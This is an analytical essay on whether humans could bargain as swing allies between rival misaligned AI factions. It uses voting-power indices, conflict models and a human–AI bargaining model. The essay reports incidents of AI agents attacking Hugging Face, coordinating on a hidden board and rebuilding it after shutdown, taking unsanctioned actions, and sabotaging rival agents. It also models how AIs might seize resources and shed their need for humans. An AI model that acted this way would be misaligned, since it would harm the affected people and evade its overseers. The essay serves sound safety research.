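# What humans could offer rival AI factions, and how that leverage declines

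## Rival AI factions and the human position between them

Advanced AI systems may come to pursue goals of their own, and these goals may differ. If such systems split into hostile groups, humans would be a third party, weaker than either side but perhaps able to tip the balance. Small states often hold that position among large ones and sometimes gain considerable influence from it. Whether humans could do the same depends on what they could offer, how badly an AI group would need it, and for how long. No such contest has taken place, so the evidence consists of formal models, thought experiments and measurements of how much AI still relies on people.

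### Basic terms

A *misaligned AI* is a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. A program meant to improve a shop's service is misaligned in a small way if it learns to write false reviews because they raise the ratings. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more serious cases, in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools. A system can be misaligned without being conscious or malicious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that more resources and continued operation can be useful to a system for almost any task, and that this alone may bring it into conflict with people.

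An *AI faction* is a group of AI systems that act together toward shared goals and against another such group. For example, ten thousand copies of one company's model, spread over several data centers, might work to acquire more computers for themselves while ten thousand copies of a competitor's model try to acquire the same computers. Two companies that use obedient AI to compete for customers do not create two AI factions, because the AI systems are pursuing people's goals.

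A *swing ally* is a weaker third party whose support decides which of two stronger rivals wins. In a parliament of 100 seats where the large parties hold 48 and 45, neither can govern alone, so the party with the remaining seven chooses which of them does. That small party has *leverage*, which is what a party can extract because it can withhold something the other needs or impose a loss on it. The only mechanic on an island can charge a high price because car owners have nobody else to ask. A neighbor who can block a shared driveway also has leverage, without supplying anything. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models human–AI bargaining using the same two sources of leverage, the AI's dependence on what humans supply and the losses humans can impose.

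Even with leverage, humans could successfully trade their support to an AI faction and still end up worse off than if AI had never existed. In bargaining theory, a party can count on no more than its *disagreement point*, which is what it ends up with if bargaining fails. Mohseni distinguishes this from the *pre-AI baseline*, how well off humans were before advanced AI, and writes the human disagreement point as (1 − δ) times that baseline, where δ is the fraction humans would lose in a breakdown. If the baseline is 100 and δ is 0.6, a breakdown leaves humans with 40. They would do well to accept an offer of 50, even though that is half of what they had before.

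### The hope of playing AIs off against each other

If AI systems end up with goals that nobody chose, there is no particular reason for one system's goals to match another's, so systems misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with each other too. They may all need the same chips and electricity, in which case each would obstruct the others at least as much as humans do. A faction in that position would benefit from allies, and humans could ask for something in return for their help.

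In one proposal, developers arrange the rivalry in advance by running several AIs side by side and setting the rewards so that each gains more from exposing the others than from conspiring with them. In another, a coalition forms without anyone designing it. AIs that share some human values, each in its own distorted way, gather around humanity because it is their obvious common reference point, and the AIs that share none of those values form an opposing bloc.

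Both versions need the accidental goals to differ, and they may not. Developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, and copies of a single model differ only in what they have been reading and doing. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how alike such copies behave. Of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. In a pricing game, agents told to maximize their own profits cooperated at customers' expense. Once they had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round, and after the researchers removed it, they still matched prices through a public listings board. Systems whose goals do conflict might also settle with each other at human expense, an objection with its own literature.

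The older and more general hope is that AI as a whole will go on needing people. Mohseni cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects people to keep bargaining power in markets and politics as long as they remain indispensable to creating value. Self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves if all humans vanished, would end that. Rivalry adds another possible source of leverage, because a faction that could survive without humans might still need them to win. Most of Mohseni's results leave this out because they treat the AI population as a single bargaining party.

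### Why several AIs might be safer than one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the preference for several AIs in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. The question is how likely it is that one superintelligent AI will shape the future (a unipolar outcome) rather than several that cooperate or compete (a multipolar outcome). They assume that the AIs plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves, so those that survive eventually become superintelligent.

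Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start from a thought experiment in which each new AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has roughly a ten percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about ten percent of its members will be aligned, so humanity will have advocates among the powerful AIs. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and with fifty it exceeds 99 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humans might keep some influence even if most of the AIs are misaligned, by joining a coalition as small states do. They give this idea, the simplest form of the swing-ally argument, only a couple of sentences.

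This argument depends heavily on the word "independent". If every developer uses the same training method, and the method either works or fails for all of them, then there is a ten percent chance that all fifty systems are aligned and a ninety percent chance that none is. A real population would fall somewhere between this case and full independence. An aligned minority must also be strong enough to matter, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein speak of a "critical mass".

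They also see a danger in having many AIs. Several superintelligences might fight long, fruitless wars, and humanity could become what they call a "civilian casualty" without being a target. They concede that if persistent conflict were likely enough, gambling on one AI might be safer. Their preference for many AIs is tentative and rests on a judgment that such conflict would be rare.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own model is less encouraging about whether several AIs would survive to compete at all. The first AI to become capable needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals (AT). A second AI appears after a lag (LT) and needs time to prepare a defense (DT). The first AI wins outright, giving a unipolar outcome, if AT < LT + DT. This is nearly certain when the average lag is 60, the average attack time 6 and the average defense time 3, but its probability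 falls to about 0.3 percent when those averages are 15, 30 and 3. They argue provisionally that attacks will be quicker to prepare than defenses, at least at low levels of investment, because a hacker needs one flaw that the defender has missed while the defender must find nearly all of them. Heavy spending on defense might reverse this.

The model does not include human help, but such help could shorten the time the follower needs for its defense. Suppose the leader's attack takes 30 days, and the follower starts 15 days behind and needs 20 days for its defense. The follower would be ready on day 35, too late to survive. If human engineers and human-owned computers cut the defense time to 10 days, the follower would be ready on day 25 and survive. The humans would have to bargain over this help early, with a system that had barely come into existence and whose goals they might not know.

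### What humans could offer

Humans could offer rival AI factions three kinds of things: services, resources under human control, and recognition. Services include repairing a cooling system, carrying a part across a city, or signing a document that the law requires a human to sign. Resources include machines, weapons and compute (the processors and electricity on which AI runs). People grant recognition when they accept a claim, for example when voters consent to a government or a court treats someone as the lawful owner of a building.

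Each of these can work as help given, help withheld or harm threatened.

| | Help given | Help withheld | Harm threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Technicians keep a faction's data center running | The technicians strike | The technicians wreck the cooling system |
| Things under human control | A government hands over processors and power | It refuses to sell either | It cuts the power line or bombs the site |
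| Recognition | Courts uphold the faction's contracts | Courts ignore its claims | Legislators outlaw it and urge the public to resist |

Withholding help gives humans leverage only if the faction cannot get the same help elsewhere. If one town's technicians strike and the next town's do not, the strike only delays the faction briefly. Threats can work even against a faction that needs nothing from anybody, but they have less force against a larger one. Mohseni measures the loss humans can impose as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources at full productivity, so the same damage counts for less as the AI grows. Losing a 100-megawatt data center cuts a faction's computing power by a fifth if it runs on 500 megawatts and by one percent if it runs on 10,000.

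The offers also differ in how easily a faction could take them without giving anything in return. It could seize a power station and leave the former owners with nothing to offer. Labor is harder to capture, because coerced workers can work slowly or badly and somebody has to watch them. Forced consent is hardly consent, though a faction might be content with the appearance of it. Recognition matters only as far as other people act on it. A court's ruling against a faction has little effect if no official will enforce it and no bank will freeze an account.

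When there are two rival factions, refusing one also helps the other. A government that would never dare to cut off a lone superintelligence might do so if a second one had promised protection, but it would then have to trust its protector.

### How things stand in late 2026

Much of this assumes AI systems that can act together on a large scale, and such systems now exist. The Anthropic researchers who studied conformity among agents also ran teams of up to 80 agents. In one trial, 45 copies of a model shared a forum, chose their own targets, and found 266 security flaws in open-source software.

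Some large groups of AI agents have formed against instructions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated. It found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its model Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions, which affected real people and organizations, in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

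Neither episode produced an AI faction. The OpenAI agents had no AI rival and were trying to get past a test. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* attributes their conduct to goals that arose from the situation, such as a strong drive toward reward, rather than to a secret goal carried from one setting to the next. Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, still expects such swarms to become more ambitious, because agents with large aims recruit more helpers and because persistent swarms are the most likely to return after developers shut them down. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents rebuilt it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) take a darker view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name. They adopt the description of the summer's swarms as a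 succession of secret AI "civilizations" with leaders and martyrs. Even on that reading, the agents formed only one camp at a time. If misaligned behavior spreads by contact among similar systems, as Anderson thinks it can, the result might be a single large bloc with no opponent for humans to side with.

The closest recorded case of rival AI sides is an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of one model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies locked one another's accounts, ran scripts that killed competing processes in a loop, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked the others out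 and then relented. So identical systems can fight when their tasks conflict. But researchers had assigned the tasks, only one program was at stake, and the agents had no reason to bid for human support. In many of the truces the agents asked a human to intervene, which made the human a referee, a role that carries authority only while the sides defer to it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates pervasive misalignment, which would show up across settings, from misalignment that depends on context. The company considers its models very unlikely to have a severe pervasive form that nobody has noticed. The lasting goals a faction needs would fall under the pervasive kind. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as their best guess that the risk of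 catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and wrote under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company redacted nothing. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Reassurance based on AI's limited ability stops holding as that ability grows. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much fuller access to the company's data, again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but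 found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

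## When a third party decides a contest

The seven-seat party can choose between rivals with 48 and 45 seats, but it would decide nothing if they held 52 and 41, because the larger rival would already have a majority. A swing ally's influence depends less on its own size than on how closely matched the stronger parties are. Game theorists measure this influence with a *power index*, which reflects how often a party is *pivotal* across all possible coalitions. A party is pivotal if it can turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it.

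### Votes and voting power

Suppose the three members of a body hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. This system is usually written [51: 50, 49, 1], with the required total, or quota, first. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) uses it to compare the two most common indices of voting power.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced one of them in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Imagine that the members join a coalition one at a time. The member whose votes first bring the total up to the quota is pivotal, and a member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. Three members can join in six orders. In the two orders where the 50-vote member goes first, the second member to join completes the majority, so the 49-vote and 1-vote members are each pivotal once.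 In the other four orders the 50-vote member is pivotal, because the other two have only 50 votes between them. The indices are therefore 4/6 for the 50-vote member and 1/6 for each of the others.

The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and the law professor John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, does not depend on the order in which members join. It counts how often each member is critical to a winning coalition, meaning that the coalition would lose without that member. Here the winning coalitions are 50 with 49, 50 with 1, and all three together. The largest member is critical in all three and each of the others in one, a total of five, so the index is 3/5 for the largest and 1/5 for each of the others. On both measures, the member with one vote has as much power as the member with 49, because either can complete a majority with the largest member and neither can win without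 it.

Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, presents the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices as different ways of counting the same event, in which member *i* turns a losing group into a winning one. The Banzhaf index counts all 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups that the other members could form equally. The Shapley–Shubik index gives a group of size *s* the weight *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!, which is the share of joining orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. Napel recommends the Banzhaf index for yes-or-no votes on proposals drafted by outsiders. The Shapley–Shubik index suits a coalition that recruits supporters and adjusts its terms as it goes, which is closer to the situation of a faction looking for allies.

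A member can also hold many votes and have no power. Banzhaf's example was the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, with 58 needed to pass a measure. The textbook chapter *Calculating Power* works through every winning coalition. Any two of the three largest members have at least 59 votes and win. One of the three largest with all the smaller members has at most 56 and loses. The town of North Hempstead, with 21 votes, could therefore never change a result, and its index was zero, like those of the two cities with 2 votes each.

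The number of votes needed to win can matter as much as how the votes are divided. As Judge Spatt (1993) recounts in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*, the board adopted a new plan in 1972 that gave North Hempstead 23 of 130 votes and set the majority at 71. The two supervisors from Hempstead, the largest town, had 70 votes between them, so they needed one more supporter, and even Glen Cove's 2 votes were enough. The board's computer analysis put North Hempstead's share of voting power at 13 percent. With a bare majority of 66, Hempstead's supervisors could have won on their own, and North Hempstead's share would again have been zero.

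### Humans between two AI factions

The same reasoning applies to a conflict if we replace votes with strength, meaning whatever helps a side win, measured on a single scale. Suppose AI faction A has strength 45, AI faction B has 40, humans have 15, and the side with the larger total wins. Any two parties beat the third, by 85 to 15, 60 to 40 or 55 to 45. Napel opens with a similar example, a council whose members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes, and points out that each needs exactly one ally. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join is always pivotal. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. Each party's Banzhaf index is also 1/3, since each is critical in two coalitions and none is critical when all three join.

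Humans would thus hold a third of the power with 15 percent of the strength. Shapley and Shubik similarly noticed that when a company has two equally large owners, the small owners have more power per share than the large ones. They took this as a sign that such a situation is "highly unstable".

Humans can choose the winner as long as their strength exceeds the gap between the two factions. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of the factions and *h* that of humans, and assume that humans are too weak to win alone. Humans choose the winner if B wins with their help, which requires *b* + *h* > *a*, and A wins with their help, which requires *a* + *h* > *b*. Together these conditions mean that |*a* − *b*| < *h*. In the example, the gap is 5 and human strength is 15. Human strength could fall to 6 and the indices would still be 1/3 each. At 4, the human index would be zero, because A's 45 would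 beat a combined 44.

If humans stay out, A wins by 45 to 40, so A needs only their neutrality, while B needs them to fight or work on its side. Humans are pivotal because they can decide which faction wins, but this doesn't determine what either faction would offer them or whether the winner would keep its promises.

If both AIs become ten times stronger and humans stay the same, A has 450, B has 400 and humans have 15. A then beats B and the humans together by 450 to 415, so the human index is zero, even though A is the same 12.5 percent stronger than B as before. B's index is also zero, despite its tenfold growth. This change comes well before the AIs have grown tenfold, because the gap between them is five times the growth factor and reaches 15 when they have tripled.

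Humans would stay pivotal only if the factions kept becoming more evenly matched as they grew, for example at 450 and 440. Human strength of 15 can cover a gap equal to a third of A's strength when A has 45, about 3 percent when A has 450, and about 0.3 percent when A has 4,500.

The rule also assumes that the stronger side wins however small its lead. In an actual fight the defender may have an advantage, which works like Nassau County's higher quota. If A needed 15 percent more strength than B to break through B's defenses, it would need 460 against B's 400. With 450 it would be in a stalemate, and human help worth 15 would end it. Humans would then matter at a gap of 50, but only because A happened to be just short of the threshold. If A had 430, their help would not be enough.

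Whether humans have any power can also depend on the number of factions. Napel describes a voting body in which one member has 1 vote and all the others have 2. If humans are the small member and face three equal factions, any two factions form a majority of the 7 votes, so humans have no power. With four factions, any three members form a majority of the 9 votes but no two do, so humans have exactly as much power as each faction. With five factions, any three factions form a majority of the 11 votes, and humans again have no power.

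### Uncertainty about who is stronger

Such all-or-nothing answers depend on knowing the strengths exactly, but humans who had to choose a side early would probably have only a rough idea of them. If the gap between A and B follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 20, there is about a 55 percent chance that it lies between −15 and 15, where humans are pivotal.

If both AIs and the typical gap between them grow tenfold, the standard deviation becomes 200 and the chance falls to about 6 percent.

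| Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that humans, with strength 15, are pivotal |
|---|---|
| 20 | 55% |
| 40 | 29% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 0.6% |

Once the typical gap is much larger than human strength, the chance that humans are pivotal is close to 0.8 × *h* divided by the standard deviation. This chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to AI growth, so humans would need to grow as fast as the AIs to keep it constant. Centering the distribution on A's actual lead, 5 at first and 50 after the growth, gives 53 percent and just under 6 percent, so the choice of center matters little here.

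The assumption that the gap grows in step with the AIs matters more. Napel explains a result of Penrose's that suggests human leverage would decline more slowly. If *n* voters each decide by an independent coin toss, the chance of a tie that one more voter could break falls only with the square root of *n*. Similarly, if AI strength consisted of many small units that picked sides independently, a hundred times as many units would widen the typical gap only tenfold, and the humans' chance of being pivotal would fall tenfold. But AI systems are unlikely to choose independently. Copies of one model behaved much alike in Anthropic's tests and would probably choose the same side. AI strength would then move in large blocks, and the gap would grow almost as fast as the blocks.

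### How decisive strength is

A weaker side sometimes wins. Economists describe this with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the strengths of the two sides into their chances of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, starts from the version that Gordon Tullock had made popular, in which A's chance is

Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ).

The exponent *m* measures how reliably the stronger side wins. Hirshleifer later called it the "decisiveness parameter" in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). In *Contest functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) model each side's performance as its effort multiplied by a random shock, and a low *m* means that the shocks matter a lot. As *m* approaches zero, the outcome approaches pure chance. As *m* approaches infinity, the stronger side always wins, which is the assumption behind the gap rule.

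Suppose two rivals are equal and an ally gives one of them 5 percent more strength. With *m* = 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51.2 percent, since 1.05/2.05 is about 0.512. With *m* = 10, it rises to 62 percent, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63 and 1.63/2.63 is about 0.62. The same help raises the chance of winning about ten times as much in the more decisive contest.

Applied to A, B and the humans, the formula gives the following chances of victory for A.

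| Strengths of A, B and humans | *m* | Humans help A | Humans stay out | Humans help B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 40, 15 | 1 | 60% | 53% | 45% |
| 45, 40, 15 | 10 | 98% | 76% | 12% |
| 450, 400, 15 | 1 | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| 450, 400, 15 | 10 | 82% | 76% | 69% |

When the AIs grow tenfold, the difference that humans can make to A's chance shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 2 if *m* is 1, and from 86 points to 13 if *m* is 10. Most of the human contribution is gone, though it does not drop to zero as it did under the gap rule. A higher *m* does not always increase the ally's influence. With *m* = 100 and strengths of 450, 400 and 15, A wins more than 99.9 percent of the time whatever humans do. A small ally matters most when the contest is both decisive and nearly even. There has been no contest between AI factions from which anyone could estimate *m*.

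Hirshleifer mainly argued that the outcome might depend on the difference between the two strengths instead of their ratio. In that version A's chance is 1/(1 + e^(*k*(B − A))), where *k* serves the same purpose as *m*. With *k* = 0.04, a value he uses in his examples, 15 units of human help raise the chances of one of two equal rivals from 50 to 65 percent, whether the rivals have 100 units each or 1,000. This formula is the most favorable to humans because their help doesn't lose value as equal rivals grow. But when the rivals are unequal, proportional growth still reduces the difference humans can make, from 29 points at 45 against 40 to 13 points at 450 against 400.

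Hirshleifer expects the ratio version to fit a uniform battlefield with full information, and the difference version to fit conflicts where the losing side has places to hide, information is poor and the winner tires. A conflict spread over many networks and countries might fit the difference version, but software does not tire, which counts against it. The economist Ewerhart notes that in accounts of military practice, each additional unit of force counts for more and more until the sides are equal, and for less and less after that. The ratio version lacks this pattern. Hwang finds no consensus on which version is more plausible and tests both, along with a formula that combines them, on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and World War II.

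### Allies whose strengths do not add up

All these calculations add human strength to AI strength, as models of group conflict commonly do. In *Compound Attrition Games* (2026), for example, a coalition's power is the sum of its members' effective efforts, and its chance of winning is its share of everyone's power, as in the formula above with *m* = 1. Real allies may achieve less together than this suggests. If B cannot trust human engineers with its code, or has to wait days for their decisions, 15 units of human strength might add only 4 to B's strength, leaving it with 44 against its rival's 45. The gap rule still holds if *h* counts only the human strength the ally can use.

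Some partners may also refuse to work together, but the indices in their usual form treat every coalition as equally plausible. Critics have long attacked this assumption, and in 1989 the US Supreme Court called the Banzhaf method "an unrealistic approach". Napel grants that the indices help little in predicting a particular vote, but defends them as a way to compare the roles that a set of rules gives to different members. A war between AI factions would have no such rules, so the indices would be only a first approximation there.

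Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, adjust the indices for this by scoring each coalition's cohesion, or how easily its members could work together, and giving more cohesive coalitions more weight. Their three-party example is close to the contest between A, B and the humans. The parties have 45, 35 and 20 percent, and any two form a majority, so each has an ordinary index of 1/3. The largest party has a cohesion of only 0.2 with one of the other parties and 0.05 with the other, while those two have a cohesion of 0.9 with each other. As cohesion is given more weight, the largest party's index falls toward zero.

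In a contest between AI factions, humanity could well be the isolated party. Two AI systems might exchange plans in seconds and inspect each other's code, while neither could easily tell whether a human government would keep a secret. The German parliament elected in 2025 shows how much power a party can lose through isolation. The far-right AfD holds 152 of 629 seats, and the ordinary Shapley–Shubik index gives it 23 percent of the power, the same as the Social Democrats with 120 seats. When Pitz and Ferraz account for the other parties' refusal to govern with the AfD, its share falls to zero, while the Christian Democrats' share rises from 40 to 52 percent and the Social Democrats' from 23 to 30.

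Isolation does not hurt a party that can win alone. Pitz and Ferraz assign an index of one to a party with an absolute majority, however much the others dislike it. After the tenfold growth, faction A could win without allies.

### Adding strength and holding a veto

An ally's size hardly matters if it supplies something a faction cannot replace. UN Security Council decisions need nine of 15 votes and the consent of all five permanent members. Leaving abstentions aside, Napel translates these rules into a weighted vote with 7 votes for each permanent member, 1 for each of the other ten and a quota of 39. If one permanent member objects, the other 14 members have only 38 votes. On the Shapley–Shubik index, a permanent member has about 19.6 percent of the power and an elected member about 0.19 percent, or about a hundred times less. The veto alone accounts for this difference, so the permanent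 members would have the same voting power even if their populations and armies were tiny.

Suppose that neither AI faction could win without some input that only humans can provide. The winning coalitions would be A with humans, B with humans, and all three together, as in [51: 50, 49, 1] with humans now as the 50-vote member. Humans would have a Shapley–Shubik index of 2/3, and each faction would have 1/6. These values don't depend on human strength, so the AIs could grow a thousandfold without changing them.

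A faction does not need consent to win, however, and one that humans refuse to supply will usually keep part of its strength. Mohseni models this with θ, the AI's *independence*, defined as the fraction of its output it could keep without human cooperation. θ ranges from 0, for an AI that can do nothing alone, to 1, for an AI that does not need people at all.

Suppose that humans supply B and refuse A when the factions have 450 and 400. A fights with 450θ, and B fights with 400 plus 15 units of direct human help, so B wins if θ is below 415/450, or about 0.92. If both AIs grow tenfold again, to 4,500 and 4,000, the threshold falls to 0.89. It never falls below 8/9, the ratio of B's strength to A's. Humans can therefore decide the contest at any scale if A depends on them for more than a ninth of its output, whereas their direct help stopped mattering once the AIs had tripled. A large enough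 rise in θ would end this kind of leverage.

This works only if humans withhold the input from one faction while supplying the other. If they withhold it from both, and both are equally dependent on it, A fights with 450θ against 400θ and still wins. Humans also have to control the only source, which makes the input a *chokepoint*, meaning something AI systems need and can get from only one supplier or one united group. If A can buy the input from other people, its effective θ returns to 1.

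When several approvals or inputs are all necessary, power shifts toward whichever is easiest to block. Shapley and Shubik observed that when legislation needs the agreement of several bodies, a body that becomes more prone to obstruction gains a larger share of the power. By that logic, a port where any worker can halt a shipment has more power over the chip supply than a port that one manager can keep open.

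A veto also takes time to work, because a refusal weakens a faction only after its stocks run out. If A has spare parts for a year and the contest lasts a month, it can fight as though θ were 1, even if it could not survive a decade without people.

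## How much human cooperation is worth to an AI

A faction that needs human help will give up only so much to get it, because beyond some point it would do better without people. Mohseni's model gives a formula for that limit. The main version covers how much a single AI population with no concern for human welfare would give up to keep people cooperating.

### The quantities in the model

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all land, energy and materials. Humans get a share *x* and the AI keeps 1 − *x*. The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources. If humans get at least a share x̄, enough to sustain their labor, institutions and infrastructure, the AI produces κ(1 − *x*). If they get less, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction θ of κ, where θ is called the AI's independence. An AI that keeps everything therefore produces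 κθ.

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources humans hold and *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, both were 1, so welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, for instance through better medicines and crops, so humans can match this pre-AI baseline with a smaller share, x_h, which equals 1/*s*. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, x_h is 0.1. With the baseline rescaled to 100, a tenth of the resources then gives humans 100, a fifth gives them 137, and all of them give 158.

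If bargaining fails, humans fall to their disagreement point, (1 − δ) times the baseline. The AI falls to κθ − κγ, where γ is the loss humans can impose on it, as a fraction of what it would produce with all the resources at full productivity. Failure means whatever happens when the two sides stop cooperating, which could be war but could also be an AI outbidding people for land and electricity.

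### How a peaceful bargain can leave humans worse off

Mohseni assumes that the two sides settle on the share that maximizes

(human welfare − human disagreement point)^(1−*p*) × (AI output − AI disagreement point)^*p*,

a standard formula that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. The exponent *p*, between 0 and 1, is the AI's bargaining power. It covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. Neither side accepts less than its disagreement point, but the formula contains no reference to how well off humans were before AI.

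Suppose *s* is 10, θ is 0.6 and δ is 0.5, and humans cannot impose any costs. A breakdown would leave human welfare at 50. If bargaining power is equal (*p* = 0.5), humans get about 16 percent of the resources and their welfare is 126, well above the baseline. If *p* is 0.9, they get about 7 percent and their welfare is 79. Both sides prefer either peaceful agreement to a breakdown, but the second leaves humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

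According to Proposition 2 in the paper, as *p* approaches 1, human welfare falls to the larger of the disagreement point and the welfare that the share x̄ provides. If x̄ is 0.02, that share gives humans a welfare of 29, so with a disagreement point of 50, the AI has to offer 50. If δ were 0.8, the disagreement point would be 20, and the AI would offer 29 because it needs people to keep working. This result holds even when θ is 0 and the AI can do nothing alone.

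An AI's bargaining power could therefore hurt humans long before the AI became independent of them. In Mohseni's illustrative example, the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise together, along with how much humans would lose from conflict, while *s* stays fixed at 3. Trade stops keeping humans above the baseline when θ is about 0.34, although a bargain that would keep them above it remains possible until θ reaches 0.67.

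### The condition for a good bargain

Proposition 1 gives the condition for such a bargain to be possible at all. The AI compares κ(1 − *x*), its output under an agreement, with κθ − κγ, what it would have without one. It prefers the agreement if *x* is less than 1 − θ + γ. Humans need more than x_h. A bargain that restores the baseline therefore exists if

max(x̄, x_h) < 1 − θ + γ.

When γ is zero and x̄ is no larger than x_h, an AI with no concern for humans can leave them above the baseline only if θ is below 1 − x_h, which is 0.9 in the example.

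When γ is zero, this condition does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI that becomes a thousand times as capable also gains a thousand times as much from human cooperation, so it will still give up the same fraction of the resources. Humans lose this leverage as the AI becomes more independent of them, which may or may not happen as its capability rises.

| Independence θ | Cost humans can impose γ | Most the AI would give | Human welfare at that share (baseline 100) |
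|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 40% | 155 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 15% | 123 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5% | 62 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 13% | 115 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 15% | 123 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 62 |

The table uses *s* = 10 and x̄ = 0.02. In the fourth row, the two sources of leverage are enough only in combination. In the last two rows, the AI does not need people, and humans stay above the baseline only if γ is more than 0.1.

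Relying on γ is a problem because it shrinks as the AI's output grows, so humans would have to do ever more damage to keep it constant. Mohseni also points out that a relationship resting only on threats isn't mutually beneficial, because the AI would be better off without humans. The AI therefore has a reason to look for a way out of the relationship.

Mohseni tested the model on 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A bargain that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but the two sides struck a bargain in only 36.8 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters and are not probabilities, but they suggest that an AI's need for human cooperation is often not enough to secure a bargain.

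### What competition between AIs adds

Mohseni then considers several AIs bidding for humans, who can work with only one of them. If the winner offers humans a share *x*, it produces κ(1 − *x*), while the others produce κθ. Each AI raises its offer until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens at *x* = 1 − θ. When θ is 0.6, humans get 40 percent, compared with 16 percent when they bargain with a single AI that has equal bargaining power.

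Competition removes the problem in Proposition 2, because a rival's offer protects humans even if they bargain badly. It does not reduce the problem in Proposition 1. However many AIs take part, bidding stops at 5 percent when θ is 0.95 and at 1 percent when θ is 0.99. Bidders that are copies of one model, or that one developer runs, may also bargain as a single party. Humans who compete with each other to supply the same thing can lose even that 5 or 1 percent.

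The limit of 1 − θ depends on the losing bidder keeping κθ. An AI that is outbid in a market carries on with lower output, but a faction that loses a war might keep nothing. Suppose two factions each have 100 units of strength, humans can add 1 unit to either, and the stronger side always wins. Humans supply about 1 percent of the winning alliance's strength, so in Mohseni's market they would get about 1 percent. In the war, human help decides which faction wins everything, so each would promise humans almost the whole prize.

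If greater strength only improves a faction's odds of winning, the highest offer lies somewhere in between. Suppose faction A wins with probability *q*₁ when humans help it and *q*₀ when they help B. If A values the prize in proportion to its size, it gains by promising humans a share *x* of it as long as *q*₁(1 − *x*) is greater than *q*₀, so the most it would promise is 1 − *q*₀/*q*₁. For the earlier contests, where a higher *m* means that the stronger side wins more reliably, this formula gives the following limits.

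| Strengths of A, B and humans | Human part of the alliance with A | Most A would promise, *m* = 1 | Most A would promise, *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 40, 15 | 25% | 25% | 88% |
| 450, 400, 15 | 3% | 3% | 15% |

When *m* is 1, the limit equals the human part of the alliance's strength, which is again Mohseni's 1 − θ. A winner-take-all prize raises the share a faction would promise humans above that limit only if the contest is also decisive and humans are close to pivotal. When *m* is 10, the human contribution is worth several times its size, though growth still sharply reduces the promised share. The weaker faction would promise more, up to 41 percent in the last case, but it has only a 31 percent chance of winning even with human help.

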